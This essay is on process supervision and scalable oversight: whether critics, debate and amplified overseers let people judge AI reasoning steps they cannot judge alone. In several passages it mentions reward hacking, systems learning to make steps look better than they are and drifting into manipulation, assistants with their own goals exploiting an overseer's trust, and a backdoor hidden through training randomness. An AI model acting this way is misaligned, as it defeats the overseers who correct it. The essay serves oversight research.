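# AI help in judging reasoning steps that people cannot judge alone

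## Judging an AI system step by step, and the limit this sets

Process supervision trains an AI system by rewarding each step of its work according to an overseer's judgment. The overseer may be a person, a person with AI assistants, or another model. A step is whatever unit the system proposes and the overseer judges, such as one inference in a proof, one action on a computer, or one short stretch of design work. The usual alternative, outcome supervision, rewards only the final result. Process supervision appeals to people who worry about what AI systems might learn to do to get a good result. However, a system rewarded only for steps its overseer approves will not learn good steps that the overseer cannot recognise. Some researchers hope to reduce this limitation by giving the overseer AI help, while others doubt that such help does more than give people another machine to trust.

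### Rewarding results and rewarding steps

Suppose an AI system is asked to design a bracket to hold a pump inside an aircraft. The bracket should be light and survive years of vibration. The system lists the loads, picks an alloy, proposes a shape, decides where to cut metal away and specifies a heat treatment.

Under outcome supervision, engineers make or simulate the bracket, shake it until it cracks, weigh it, and turn the two measurements into a reward. Every step shares in that reward, whether clever or careless, and nobody needs to know why the design works. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), such rewards are easy to produce wherever an automatic check exists, and they are common in mathematics, coding and games. Their weakness is that a single score at the end does not show which step caused the success or failure.

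A system can therefore reach a good result through bad steps. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) includes an example, chosen for its bad reasoning, from a language model that had learned from final answers alone. The model had to work out how many face masks a man uses in two days. It wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied by two, and got the correct answer, 12. A solution with sound steps would have earned the same reward. The more serious danger is reward hacking, in which a system earns high reward through behaviour its designers did not want. If the test rig shakes the bracket only up and down, the system can earn full marks for a bracket that snaps when the aircraft rolls. Engineers can repair the rig only if they notice the flaw.

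Under process supervision, before anyone cuts metal, an engineer reads each proposed step and scores it on what she knows at that moment. Results from the test rig do not affect the reward. *Supervise Process, Not Outcomes* (Stuhlmüller and Byun, 2022), written for the research organisation Ought, defines process-based systems by their "human-understandable task decompositions, with direct supervision of reasoning steps". One of its comparisons is the James Webb Space Telescope, which engineers and astronomers expected to work because they understood its modules and the plan for deploying it, without anyone having launched earlier versions to see which survived.

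Stuhlmüller and Byun give two reasons for judging a system's steps rather than its outcomes. First, in long-range forecasting, policy decisions and much theoretical research, outcomes arrive late or never, so a method that needs them has little to learn from. Second, a system that gains nothing from measured outcomes has no incentive to fake them. Uesato and colleagues add the case of an assistant that deals with the same user repeatedly. An assistant rewarded for the user's total satisfaction can increase its reward by nudging the user towards tastes that are easier to satisfy, whereas one rewarded by a rating of each single action gains nothing from the later change in taste.

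The first large experiments were in mathematics. On grade-school problems, Uesato and colleagues found similar rates of wrong final answers under both methods, but far fewer faulty reasoning steps when the feedback was on the steps or came from a model trained to imitate such feedback. On harder problems, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, showed that a scoring model trained on people's labels for each step beat one trained on final answers, and picked a correct solution for 78.2 per cent of the problems. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, proved that outcome supervision is statistically no harder than process supervision, up to factors polynomial in the number of steps, provided the training data cover the situations the system will meet. The theorem assumes that the step rewards are correct, so it doesn't apply when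 an overseer scores steps wrongly. Mathematics is also an easier setting for outcome supervision than some others because, as Uesato and colleagues point out, a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer, whereas elsewhere bad behaviour can improve the measured result.

### The endorsability ceiling

Endorsing a step means approving it as good on the evidence available when the system proposes it. A training procedure used by Uesato and colleagues shows the effect of rewarding endorsement. At each point in a solution, the model generated 96 candidate next steps, and a scoring model trained on human labels rated them all. The best-rated candidate became the next step. The researchers then trained the model to imitate these choices, so it learned to produce the steps that the scoring model rated highest.

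When the system designs the bracket under this procedure, its candidates include a conventional rib that saves 5 per cent of the weight and an odd, lopsided rib that saves 20 per cent. The engineer rates the conventional rib 8 out of 10, but she rates the lopsided one 3 because she cannot see how it carries the load. Training therefore favours the conventional rib. The system may be able to work out that the lopsided one is better, but it gets no reward for this, because reward depends on her rating, which stays at 3. A more capable system would generate even better ribs, and even more of them would be passed over because of low ratings.

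The endorsability ceiling is the limit on a process-supervised system's ability that comes from rewarding only steps its overseer can recognise as good. In each situation, training pushes the system towards the highest-rated step, and the loss is the gap in real worth between that step and the best one the system could have proposed. Closing this gap requires better ratings rather than better proposals.

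The limit is higher than it may sound, because recognising a good step is often much easier than thinking of it. An engineer who would never have invented a certain shape may see its merit within a minute, and a system that proposes such shapes all day can go well beyond what she could design alone. But Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"*, points out that the overseer must be able to pick the useful proposal out of a thousand or a million similar ones, which is much harder than confirming it once somebody has said it is right. The limit also applies only to what this training teaches. A system may have other abilities from earlier training on human text, and the step ratings need not remove them.

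Uesato and colleagues give chip design as a real problem where this limit would matter. Outcome feedback on power consumption and chip area can improve a chip's layout without anyone understanding the layout. Process-based feedback would need overseers with detailed expert knowledge of chip design. They write that for process-based methods to compete in general, human understanding has to improve, through AI assistance or through training and better tools.

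The best-known example of a good step that experts would have rejected comes from the board game Go. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google DeepMind, played the champion Lee Sedol, and its 37th move in the second game looked so strange that professional commentators at first took it for a mistake. Hassabis (2026) recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* that about a hundred moves later, the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it to win. Google put the chance of a human playing the move at 1 in 10,000, but people can admire a move they would never have played. The commentators' first reaction is better evidence that experts would have rejected the move, because they saw it and judged it bad.

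AlphaGo learned first from human games and then from hundreds of thousands of games against itself, which strengthened the strategies that won. That second stage is outcome supervision. If professionals had scored each move before seeing how the game went, their scores would have taught the program to avoid Move 37. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) observe in *MONA* that Go is a special case because its rules define winning perfectly. Where the reward only approximates what people want, a baffling step that scores well may be a discovery, or it may exploit a mistake in the reward. People cannot be counted on to tell which, and the ceiling set by their step-by-step judgments excludes both.

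### Two senses of "endorse"

OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), a short account of the work by Lightman and colleagues, says one benefit of the method is that it trains a model to produce reasoning "endorsed by humans". The dispute over AI help depends on the difference between two possible meanings of this phrase.

An engineer may endorse the lopsided rib because she understands why it is good. She traces the load from the pump through the rib to the bolts and finds that the metal is where the stress is. Or she may endorse it because a source she trusts rates it as good, such as a senior colleague, simulation software, or an AI assistant with a good record. In both cases she records the same approval and the system receives the same reward.

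Accepting things on authority is not wrong in itself. The same engineer takes the strength of her alloy from a published table and has never tested it. If she sees why the rib works, she can still approve it after learning that whoever proposed it was incompetent or lying, but if she accepted it on someone's word, her approval is only as reliable as that person. Uesato and colleagues make the related point that a person who scores intermediate steps might be evaluating the steps themselves or deferring to evaluations of where they led.

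An engineer who accepts her AI assistant's word can approve ribs that she would never understand, which raises the limit on what the system can learn. But the system is then learning what the assistant endorses, and her approval no longer provides the human judgment that was supposed to keep the training honest. In many cases she relies on the assistant only in part. If it claims that a particular weld will crack, she can check that weld herself, but she still relies on the assistant for the belief that there is no worse flaw elsewhere.

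### Two pass rates

Overseers make mistakes even without AI help. Lightman and colleagues gave their labellers a screening test of 30 questions and admitted those who agreed with the researchers' own labels at least 75 per cent of the time. Uesato and colleagues threw away about a fifth of their step labels, because annotators disagreed too often or the problems were ambiguous. Any kind of help should therefore be judged by how it changes the overseer's pattern of mistakes, which can be described by the shares of good and bad steps that the overseer endorses, called the sound-step and unsound-step pass rates. Help raises the limit when it increases the sound-step pass rate without increasing the unsound-step pass rate.

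Take 1,000 proposed steps in the design of brackets, of which 400 are sound and 600 unsound. All the numbers below are invented.

| The engineer judges... | Sound steps endorsed (of 400) | Unsound steps endorsed (of 600) | Sound-step pass rate | Unsound-step pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| alone | 200 | 60 | 50% | 10% |
| with an assistant that traces the load path for her to check | 300 | 60 | 75% | 10% |
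| with an assistant that praises every proposal fluently | 300 | 330 | 75% | 55% |

The assistant that traces load paths helps the engineer recognise 100 good steps that she used to reject, without leading her to endorse any more bad ones. The system can now learn those steps, so the ceiling has risen. The assistant that praises everything also leads her to endorse 100 more good steps, but with them 270 more bad ones. She could have reached the same totals with no assistant by endorsing the steps she would have endorsed alone and tossing a coin for each of the rest. The share of her endorsed steps that are sound falls from 77 per cent when she works alone to 48 per cent with this assistant, and a system in training would soon learn which bad steps she endorses.

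The two assistants would look equally good if we measured only how often sound steps are approved. Overall accuracy can mislead as well. Suppose that 900 of the 1,000 steps had been sound and the pass rates had stayed the same. The engineer would then give the right verdict 54 per cent of the time alone and 72 per cent with the flatterer. The flattery carries no information, but approving more steps raises accuracy when most steps are sound. An experiment on AI help therefore has to report the approval rates for both sound and flawed steps, or use a mix of steps in which leniency alone does not raise accuracy.

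The two rates alone do not show whether the engineer endorses a step because she has checked it or because the assistant recommended it. If the assistant is honest and usually right, an engineer who simply follows its recommendations might also have rates of 75 and 10 per cent, the same as with the load paths, and by the definition above the ceiling would have risen. The difference appears only when the assistant recommends bad steps, through error or because its training has taught it to. An engineer who traces the loads will still refuse most of them, while one who follows recommendations will pass however many the assistant recommends.

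Researchers have proposed three main forms of help. In critique, a model looks for flaws in a proposed step and reports them to the judge, the person or model that decides. In debate, two AI systems with opposed incentives argue before a judge who is less capable than they are. An amplified overseer is a person or model that judges with the help of many AI calls, each handling part of the question.

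There are three views of what this help achieves. The first is that it raises the limit, because a judge can often check a well-chosen objection or argument without being able to find it. The second is that it mostly shifts trust from the system to the assistants. Byrnes is close to this view. He thinks thorough, AI-assisted audits would reduce the loss of moves like AlphaGo's but not eliminate it. The third is that overseers should accept a limit for the sake of safety and reward only the steps they understand, as Farquhar and colleagues propose for future systems far more capable than people.

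## The view that AI help raises the limit

Researchers who think AI help raises the limit on which reasoning steps people can judge expect that a person can often tell a sound step from an unsound one once an AI system has shown her where to look. They do not expect people to understand everything a powerful system does. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), written at OpenAI, presents the best-known version of the idea. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), written mostly at DeepMind, makes a closely related argument. Google DeepMind now pursues the idea under the name "amplified oversight".

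### What the help should achieve

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah and colleagues (2025) base the aim of DeepMind's programme on an ideal overseer, who knows everything an AI system "knew" when it produced its outputs and always judges correctly whether to endorse them. Such an overseer could rule out that the system was pursuing something its designers did not want. Amplified oversight aims for a person's feedback on each output to be as good as it would be if she understood all the system's reasons for producing it and had unlimited ability to reflect on the right decision.

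With AI help, the engineer should rate the lopsided rib as she would if she knew everything the system knows about it and could think for as long as she liked. If help achieved this, her judgment would be limited by what the system knows rather than by what she can see for herself.

The definition sets a standard for the engineer's rating but not for how she reaches it, so she could meet it by obeying an infallible assistant without understanding anything. Shah and colleagues do not want to meet it that way. They warn that AI systems asked to explain their own outputs might give convincing explanations in bad faith, and that a rater "spoon-fed" an answer might always defer. They look instead for training arrangements that give people good reason to expect honest help. Because nobody can observe the ideal engineer, nobody can directly measure how close an arrangement comes to matching her.

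### Checking, finding and knowing where to look

The case for this view starts from the premise that checking an answer is often easier than finding one, so that an overseer can train a system to do things she cannot do herself. Leike and colleagues explicitly assume this about many of the tasks people care about. They note that it fails for yes-or-no questions, where judging an answer is as hard as giving one, but think it holds again if the user also asks for an explanation.

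Computer science has a precise version of the distinction between solving a problem and checking a solution. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of problems for which it can check a proposed solution that quickly, and most computer scientists believe that NP contains problems outside P. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the everyday example of a Sudoku puzzle, which takes a long time to solve and moments to check.

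*Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (Leike, 2022) finds the same pattern in sport, consumer products, employment and academic research. Writing a paper for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, takes more than 1,000 hours by Leike's estimate, while four reviews of it take about 12. Yet committees that reviewed the same papers agreed on whether to accept them 77 per cent of the time. Chance could account for much of this agreement, since two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree 62.5 per cent of the time. Agreement also doesn't show that either committee was right. Still, the committees agreed more often than chance would predict, and reviewing a paper took about a hundredth of the time needed to write it.

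This argument shows only that an overseer's unaided limit lies above what she could produce herself. Supporters of AI help add that a helper can direct her to the part of the work that matters. An overseer who has to search a long piece of work will probably miss a single flaw in it. If an AI system can find the flaw, and she can recognise it when she sees it, she can reject work that she would have approved alone. Shah and colleagues give the example of a contract of several thousand pages. Even expert lawyers would need a very long time to confirm that it does what their clients wanted. A second AI system, trained to look for flaws, could pick out a few lines, and a lawyer could quickly judge whether they defeat the clients' purpose.

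Irving and colleagues extend this into a series of levels. At the first, a person shows the system how to do a task, and at the next she judges the system's attempt. If the attempt is too hard to judge, a system can point out a flaw in it. That criticism may also be wrong, so another system can point out a flaw in the criticism, and so on. The highest level is debate, in which two opposed systems continue this exchange until they reach something the person can judge. The central claim of Irving and colleagues is that in debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they say that only experiments can show where this is true.

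The argument from attention depends on reviewers being able to recognise the flaw out of context and knowing what the work was for. A lawyer who had misunderstood her clients would misjudge the relevant lines even if an AI pointed them out.

### Help that can be checked

Suppose an AI system writes a 200-line function that tells an airline when each aircraft part is next due for inspection. A reviewer reads it twice and finds nothing wrong. A critic model then reports that the function fails when the last inspection was on 31 January 2027 and the interval is one month. Line 143 adds one to the month, giving 31 February, which rolls over to 3 March. The airline's rules require the last day of February. The reviewer runs the function with that inspection date and interval, gets 3 March and rejects the step.

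Her verdict does not depend on the critic's honesty or ability. If the critic had invented the bug, the function would have returned 28 February and she would have dismissed the report within a minute. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike describes this kind of help, in which the assistant names an input and the line where the code goes wrong, and the person confirms it.

If the critic had reported only that the function was unsafe, the reviewer would have nothing to run. She could either go back to the 200 lines with no better idea of where to look or take the critic's word.

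A judge can check an AI's help if she can find out for herself, with the time and tools she has, whether what it reports is true. One test is to ask what the help would be worth if the helper were trying to deceive her. A bare warning that a step is wrong would be worth nothing, but an input that makes the step fail would be worth as much as ever. For a factual claim, a quotation that the judge can look up serves the same purpose as the failing input. Irving and colleagues make this a condition of debate, requiring that whatever the debaters reveal be something they cannot fake, since arguing over a coin toss is pointless if nobody ever shows the coin.

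There is some evidence that the distinction matters in practice. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked people to fact-check AI-written sentences, including some on which the AI assistant had low confidence. Search results and quoted evidence helped them without making them too trusting, but they relied too much on the assistant when shown its verdict, explanation and confidence. Even the search results and quotes stopped helping as the raters gained practice.

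A reviewer can check the bugs that a critic reports, but not whether it has missed any. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 of 100 functions are sound and 40 contain a bug. Working alone, a cautious reviewer approves only the functions she can follow, 30 of the sound ones and 4 of the faulty ones. Her sound-step pass rate is 50 per cent and her unsound-step pass rate is 10 per cent. She then gets a critic that produces a failing input for 36 of the 40 faulty functions, and she approves every function for which it produces none. All 60 sound functions now pass, because no failing input exists for them, and so do the 4 faulty ones that the critic missed. The limit has risen because her sound-step pass rate is now 100 per cent and her unsound-step pass rate is still 10 per cent.

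If the critic had found only 20 of the 40 bugs, the same policy would have passed half of the faulty functions. The reviewer confirms every bug the critic reports, but her new policy also relies on how many it misses, which she can't learn from the reports. She can estimate its miss rate by planting known bugs and counting how many it finds. In his talk, Leike recommends a similar trial, in which researchers add a subtle flaw to a good answer, show people either the original or the flawed version, and see whether those with AI help detect the flaw more often. An audience member pointed out that a weakness of this method is that an assistant might notice that somebody had tampered with the answer without noticing what was wrong with it.

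### Splitting the judgment and improving the helpers

A hard judgment may also break into easy ones. If the soundness of a large step depends on the soundness of its parts, and the overseer and her helpers can judge each part, she can combine the answers to judge the whole. The engineer may never see at a glance how the lopsided rib works, but she can check that the forces balance at one bolt and that the stress at one corner stays below what the alloy can bear. Overseers built from many AI calls divide the parts among those calls. In debate, two opposing systems choose which part the judge examines.

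Go is an unusually clear case. Nobody much weaker than AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo, can judge one of its moves on sight. But Irving and colleagues point out that a second copy of AlphaZero can show the best reply, the first copy can answer that, and so on until the game is over, when even a novice can count the score. Playing out the game this way on a spare board might have given the commentators a reason to accept Move 37 when they saw it. In most other work, though, there is no score to count, and a person has to judge the end of the argument.

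Splitting a judgment works only if the parts can be judged separately and somebody chooses the right parts. Shah and colleagues name the choice of subproblems as the main difficulty with such methods. For example, an engineer who checked only the bracket's joints might find each one strong enough and approve the bracket, even though the whole bracket vibrates in time with the pump.

The remaining argument is that AI helpers improve along with the systems they help people judge. AI can attempt increasingly difficult tasks, while people's unaided ability to judge the results does not improve. But the progress that lets a system write subtler code should also produce better critics of code, so the gap between the system and an overseer with AI help need not widen. Leike's talk describes the result as a series of levels. People judge the easiest tasks alone and use those judgments to train assistants,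 which help them judge harder tasks and train better assistants. Leike and colleagues call this recursive reward modelling, and they hope it can allow them to train a system that finds moves as good as Move 37 without also rewarding it for exploiting faults in the reward.

AI help can raise the limit only if models get better at finding and explaining flaws as fast as they get better at producing work, and only if they report the flaws they find. OpenAI compared the flaws that its models could detect with the flaws that they described when asked for a critique. Leike reports that the gap was surprisingly small but, worryingly, did not shrink as the models grew. At the higher levels, people also depend on assistants whose work they cannot judge directly, and Leike's talk treats when to trust such an assistant as a core open problem. A system might learn to recognise the tasks that nobody can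 check and disregard people's instructions on those.

### Wentworth's objection

The alignment researcher John Wentworth rejects the premise that checking is generally easier than finding. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth (2024) expects that anyone who researched an ordinary household item in depth, such as a fridge, carpet or desk, would usually find flaws that the buyer had never noticed but would gladly have paid to avoid. Because buyers don't notice these flaws, manufacturers have no reason to fix them. Wentworth expects that people who hand alignment research to AI systems will likewise receive work with serious defects because they do not know what to look for.

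In the discussion below the essay, Wentworth adds the case of a contractor who delivers a large piece of code. Software tools can prove that code meets a specification, but writing down exactly what one wants may be as much work as writing the code. In another case, 100 people each build part of a product, and the product fails. One of them may be unable to tell, even afterwards, whether her part caused the failure.

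One of several people who replied to Wentworth pointed out that the claim was that checking is easier than making, and that he had refuted the stronger claim that checking is easy. By this reasoning, a hidden defect in a fridge counts against the claim only if the buyer could build a better fridge more easily than she could notice the defect. Others observed that people can tell whether a bottle leaks or a chair is comfortable without being able to make either. Another person accused Wentworth of sliding from "some properties are hard to verify" to "all the important ones are". Wentworth answered that one such property is enough if people's survival depends on it, and gave the example of whether an AI system is deceiving them strategically. His critic thought that people could catch some kinds of deception, which would be evidence of how prone a training method was to producing the rest,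 and also denied that Christiano holds the general view Wentworth described.

Whether help improves the overseer's checking matters more for the endorsability ceiling than whether checking is easier than making. Wentworth's fridge buyers have no critic. If a helper told them that the door seal usually fails after four years and showed them the repair records, they would no longer overlook the defect. Wentworth's objection still holds when nobody reports the defect, or when the buyer does not know what she wants from a fridge and so cannot tell whether a reported defect is important.

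Another reply was that a good reviewer who cannot follow a piece of code asks for a simpler version. This protects her against many tricks, but it also creates the limit, because she sends back sound code that she cannot follow. Leike accepts this drawback. If a system writes code that relies on an "intuition" that some large number is prime, and can give no evidence for it, the assistant can point this out. The overseers then reject the code, whether or not the number is prime.

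Leike also grants that checking work may no longer be easier than doing it when the work comes from an adversary. A malicious system could hide a backdoor in another model by controlling only the random numbers used in training, and a reviewer who had never heard of this trick would miss it. If reviewers fear that code could break out of its test environment, they cannot run it, and rewriting it may be easier than finding what is hidden in it. The inspection-date function was easier to check, partly because the reviewer could safely run it.

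### Where the case is strong and where it is weak

The case for AI help is strongest when the judge can test what the helper reports. In code, she can test a reported bug, but it is much harder to test the claim that no bugs remain. Formal proofs can be checked more completely, because a proof-checking program can confirm every inference and she has to judge only whether the theorem is the one she wanted proved. Help also works well for factual claims when the evidence fits in a short quotation from a source she can open.

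AI help is poorly suited to strategy, research taste and long-range forecasting. A helper can show a forecaster that she has misremembered how often similar events happened, or that her probabilities add up to more than 100 per cent. But the forecast depends largely on how much weight she gives each consideration, and she cannot test those weights until the event happens or fails to happen. Much the same is true of deciding whether a research question deserves two years of work. This is awkward for supporters of process supervision, because Stuhlmüller and Byun recommended it for uses that include long-range forecasting and policy.

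Recent experience at Anthropic, the AI company that Leike later joined, supports this division. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike (2026) reports that for much of 2025 the company's research on AI-assisted oversight focused on "hard fuzzy tasks" and made little progress. The researchers do not really know why. Their best guess is that the fuzzy tasks for which they have correct answers do not benefit from reasoning, so techniques built on reasoning help little. Leike remains optimistic about automating alignment research, partly because decisions of taste take up very little of researchers' time, and because models could try many ideas and leave people to filter the results.

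Some good steps may have no reasons that anyone could show to a judge. Shah and colleagues call these "inferences without succinct justification", and think they could arise from statistical patterns in large amounts of data or from concepts that cannot be described briefly in words. The system may favour the lopsided rib because thousands of slightly similar shapes have lasted well, even though there is no load path that a helper could trace for the engineer. Shah and colleagues say that amplified oversight should take such reasons into account, but most of its methods rely on AI systems producing explanations or arguments. Without an explanation or argument, the engineer must either reject the rib or approve it based on the system's record.

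## The view that AI help moves trust onto the assistants

Other researchers suspect that AI help usually leaves the engineer relying on AI critics and auditors that she can judge no better than she could judge the lopsided rib. They suspect this most strongly for the steps AI help is supposed to add, the good ones she would have rejected when working alone.

### What a critic's silence is worth

The reviewer who checks inspection software with a critic model uses the critic's reports only to reject code. In the invented example with 60 sound and 40 faulty functions, she approved 30 sound functions that she could not follow by herself. Her only evidence that they were sound was that the critic had reported no fault in them.

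Help that she can check therefore lets her reject more bad steps, but the limit rises only when she approves more good ones, and many of those approvals depend on an assistant reporting no flaw when she cannot check that there is none. This argument applies to the common arrangement in which a step passes if nobody finds anything wrong with it, but not to every kind of help. An assistant that traces a load path gives the engineer a positive reason to approve a rib, and an assistant that shows why a suspicious line of code is harmless can remove a doubt that would have made her reject it.

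What she can conclude from silence depends on how often the critic finds a flaw when there is one. Let s be the share of proposed steps that are sound, and d the share of flawed steps in which the critic finds the flaw. If she sees through any false alarms, the share of sound steps among those that draw no valid objection is

s / (s + (1 − s)(1 − d)).

Suppose 60 per cent of steps are sound and a critic reports no flaw in a step. If the critic catches 90 per cent of flawed steps, a reviewer can be 94 per cent confident that the step is sound. If it catches half of them, she can be 75 per cent confident, and if it catches none, she is still at 60 per cent. She sees the same blank report in all three cases.

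She can measure d by planting known flaws, as Leike recommends, but people can plant only the flaws they can think of. A critic might find 95 of 100 planted date errors and miss every flaw of a kind no reviewer has heard of, the kind she most needs help with. Another AI system could plant subtler flaws, but then she relies on that system to choose flaws like those in real work.

A critic's silence is also better evidence that the reasoning is sound if the critic loses something by staying silent. In debate, as Irving and colleagues designed it, the opponent wins by exposing a flaw, so it loses reward by leaving one unmentioned. An assistant that gets the same reward whether or not it objects has no such incentive. However, the opponent gains only from flaws that it can both find and demonstrate to the judge. If it finds a flaw that it cannot show her, raising it earns no reward, and she again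 hears no successful objection.

### What the auditor does not know

Byrnes's objections in *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"* would apply even if every assistant were honest. They concern a version of process supervision proposed by Holden Karnofsky. The AI system thinks inside a sealed computing environment, for hours if necessary, and then proposes a step such as sending an email. Now and then an auditor rates a proposal before anyone carries it out, and only these ratings train the system. Byrnes illustrates the strange incentives with an employee who has no reason to care whether her project succeeds, because each time she writes an email she believes that the world will end just before she presses Send and that her boss will then judge whether sending it looked wise.

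Suppose the system is designing an aircraft and proposes to ask the bolt supplier what temperature its factory uses to temper steel. This may be an excellent question, but the auditor cannot tell without knowing a lot about metallurgy and the state of the design, and she has not spent months on the project. She also cannot assume that the system chose the question because the project needs the answer, since its training rewards only what looks good to her. She therefore has to be able to pick this question out of a huge number that look just as sensible. Byrnes expects such a project to go worse than if the auditor ran it herself, unless each audit comes close to redoing the work so far.

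Steps that gather information raise a further problem, because they make sense only if the system really is unsure. In another of Byrnes's examples, a system working on laser sensors for cars proposes to spend $225 on the official laser safety standard because it is unsure how to calculate a legal limit. It might already have worked out the answer and be claiming uncertainty because careful-sounding proposals score well. The auditor can ask whether she and her AI assistants would be unsure, but the system may have learned things during the project that they have not, and they may know things that it does not. Tools that could read the system's uncertainty from its internal workings would show whether the claim is true, but Byrnes assumes that nobody has them.

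AI help reduces the first of these problems by moving trust onto the assistant. An assistant could read the whole project record and show the auditor the entry where a test bolt cracked. She can check that entry herself, but she relies on the assistant to judge that it matters more than the thousands she has not read. With the laser standard, even a thorough and honest assistant can only report whether it would be unsure itself.

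Byrnes grants that AI-assisted audits would help, but he still expects some good steps to be lost because people cannot follow them. He calls this loss a tax on capability and suspects it may be so large that the audited system could do nothing significant. However, he assumes a future kind of AI that plans and learns by trial and error, and he warns that his conclusions may not apply to language models. In 2023 he also thought the tax on existing systems might be zero or even negative, and he worried that his objections had good answers he had not found.

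As Byrnes reports their exchange, Karnofsky sees the method as a modest safeguard, meant to avoid accidentally rewarding an AI for seeking power in the real world and never meant to solve the whole problem. Byrnes points out that it also trains the system to make steps look better than they are. He expects its explanations to drift from clarification into manipulation, and into outright falsehood where auditors cannot check. Karnofsky replies that this sort of tendency does not lead to an AI escaping control, and Byrnes accepts the point. They still disagree about whether the system might acquire dangerous long-term goals anyway. Karnofsky thinks this is noticeably less likely than trouble from rewarding the pursuit of unintended outcomes, while Byrnes regards it as a massive unsolved problem.

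If Karnofsky is right, the harm from an auditor trusting a mistaken assistant will mostly be bad bolts and wasted money. That assumes the assistant's mistakes are honest. An assistant with goals of its own could use her trust to get a harmful step approved, and Farquhar and colleagues warn about delegated approval for related reasons.

### Assistants that make the same mistakes

Asking more than one assistant is a useful precaution only if their mistakes differ. Suppose three assistants each miss a fifth of the flaws in bracket designs. If their mistakes are unrelated, all three will miss a given flaw less than 1 per cent of the time. If they learned from the same text and miss the same flaws, that figure rises to 20 per cent, and the engineer gains nothing by consulting the second and third.

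In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel and colleagues measured how alike models' mistakes are. Simple agreement is a poor measure, because two accurate models often agree just by both being right. They therefore compared the observed agreement with the agreement to be expected from two models of the same accuracy whose errors are unrelated:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

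For example, suppose two models each answer 80 per cent of four-option questions correctly. If their errors are unrelated, they should both be right on 64 per cent of questions and choose the same wrong option on about 1 per cent, so their expected agreement is about 65 per cent. If they agree on 80 per cent, their similarity is about 0.42. Unrelated errors give a score of 0 and identical answers a score of 1. The full measure also uses the probability that each model assigns to each option.

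The researchers then had models grade other models' answers. One judge, a version of Google's Gemma 2, graded about 8,700 answers from each of 38 models. Judges favoured models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for how accurate those models were. In a separate test, the researchers trained stronger models on labels from weaker ones and found larger gains when the two models knew different things. This is encouraging for those who hope a weaker overseer can teach a stronger system, but it also means that a model gains less from a teacher much like itself. The researchers also found that models' mistakes have become more alike as models have become more capable.

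These experiments show that agreement between models is weaker evidence than it looks. The trend also gives less reason to hope that helpers will keep up with the systems they judge, because a helper that improves by becoming more like the system will overlook more of the same flaws. The experiments mostly used questions with known answers, so they do not show how often two systems would overlook the same flaw in months of engineering work.

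### Knowing on someone else's word

People relied on experts they could not check long before AI. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig defends this reliance, arguing that a person can have good reason to believe something because she has good reason to think that an expert has good reason to believe it, even if she cannot gather, assess, or understand the expert's evidence. He adds that it is often irrational for her to make up her own mind, since her opinion would be cruder than the expert's.

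Hardwig's main example is a physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and teams measured 300,000 events to find the 47 they were looking for. No single author could have done the experiment, and many would not know how the team arrived at a given number in the paper. Hardwig concludes that if anyone knows the result, either a person can know something without having the evidence for it or fully understanding it, or the community as a whole knows it and no individual member does.

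On either reading, an overseer who approves a rib on an assistant's word might still know that it is sound, so moving trust is not a fault in itself. But Hardwig sets conditions that AI help may fail to meet. The chain of people vouching for each other has to end with someone who has the evidence. The layperson also needs reasons to think the expert competent, and Hardwig admits that a layperson can catch only the more obvious frauds. If she asks other experts about the first one, she has "only extended and refined" her reliance. A biased or dishonest expert matters more to a layperson than to fellow experts, who can test his arguments and find him out.

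AI assistants could catch each other's mistakes in the same way, but less reliably the more those mistakes overlap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* notes that corroboration by other speakers can add to the justification for a belief. Agreement among three assistants with the same blind spot adds very little justification.

Almassi (2007), in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, disputes Hardwig's claim that an expert's word gives the layperson no evidence for the belief itself. Hardwig himself holds that experts also depend on other experts' word, so if his claim were right, they too would often lack evidence for what they pass on. For an overseer, how strongly an assistant's word supports a judgment matters more than whether it counts as evidence, and that strength depends on the assistant's record on similar steps.

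A version of this argument arose over the four colour theorem. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved in 1976 that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. Their proof divides the problem into more than a thousand cases, too many to work through without a computer. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that a proof had always been something a mathematician could read through and check, and that accepting this one changed the idea of proof, because part of the case for it was evidence that a machine had worked properly. Critics replied that by the same reasoning much traditional proof also depends on empirical evidence. Someone who checks a long proof by hand has to trust her memory, her notes and the people who proved the results she cites.

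The computer scientist John McCarthy thought the remedy was more computing. In a *Letter to Mathematical Intelligencer* (1986), he proposed a program accompanied by a proof that "if the program says yes, the theorem is true". A proof-checking program could check that proof.

### Seventeen million lines of proof

Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs, has come close to what McCarthy wanted. A proof in Lean is explicit enough for a program called the kernel to check every inference. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) presents Lean as an answer to a "trust bottleneck" in mathematics: no researcher can personally verify everything she relies on. Lean is an unusually clear test of the view that help only moves trust, because a reader of an AI-written proof need not care how the AI found it or whether the AI is honest. But she does need the kernel to work correctly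 and the formal statement to mean what she thinks it means.

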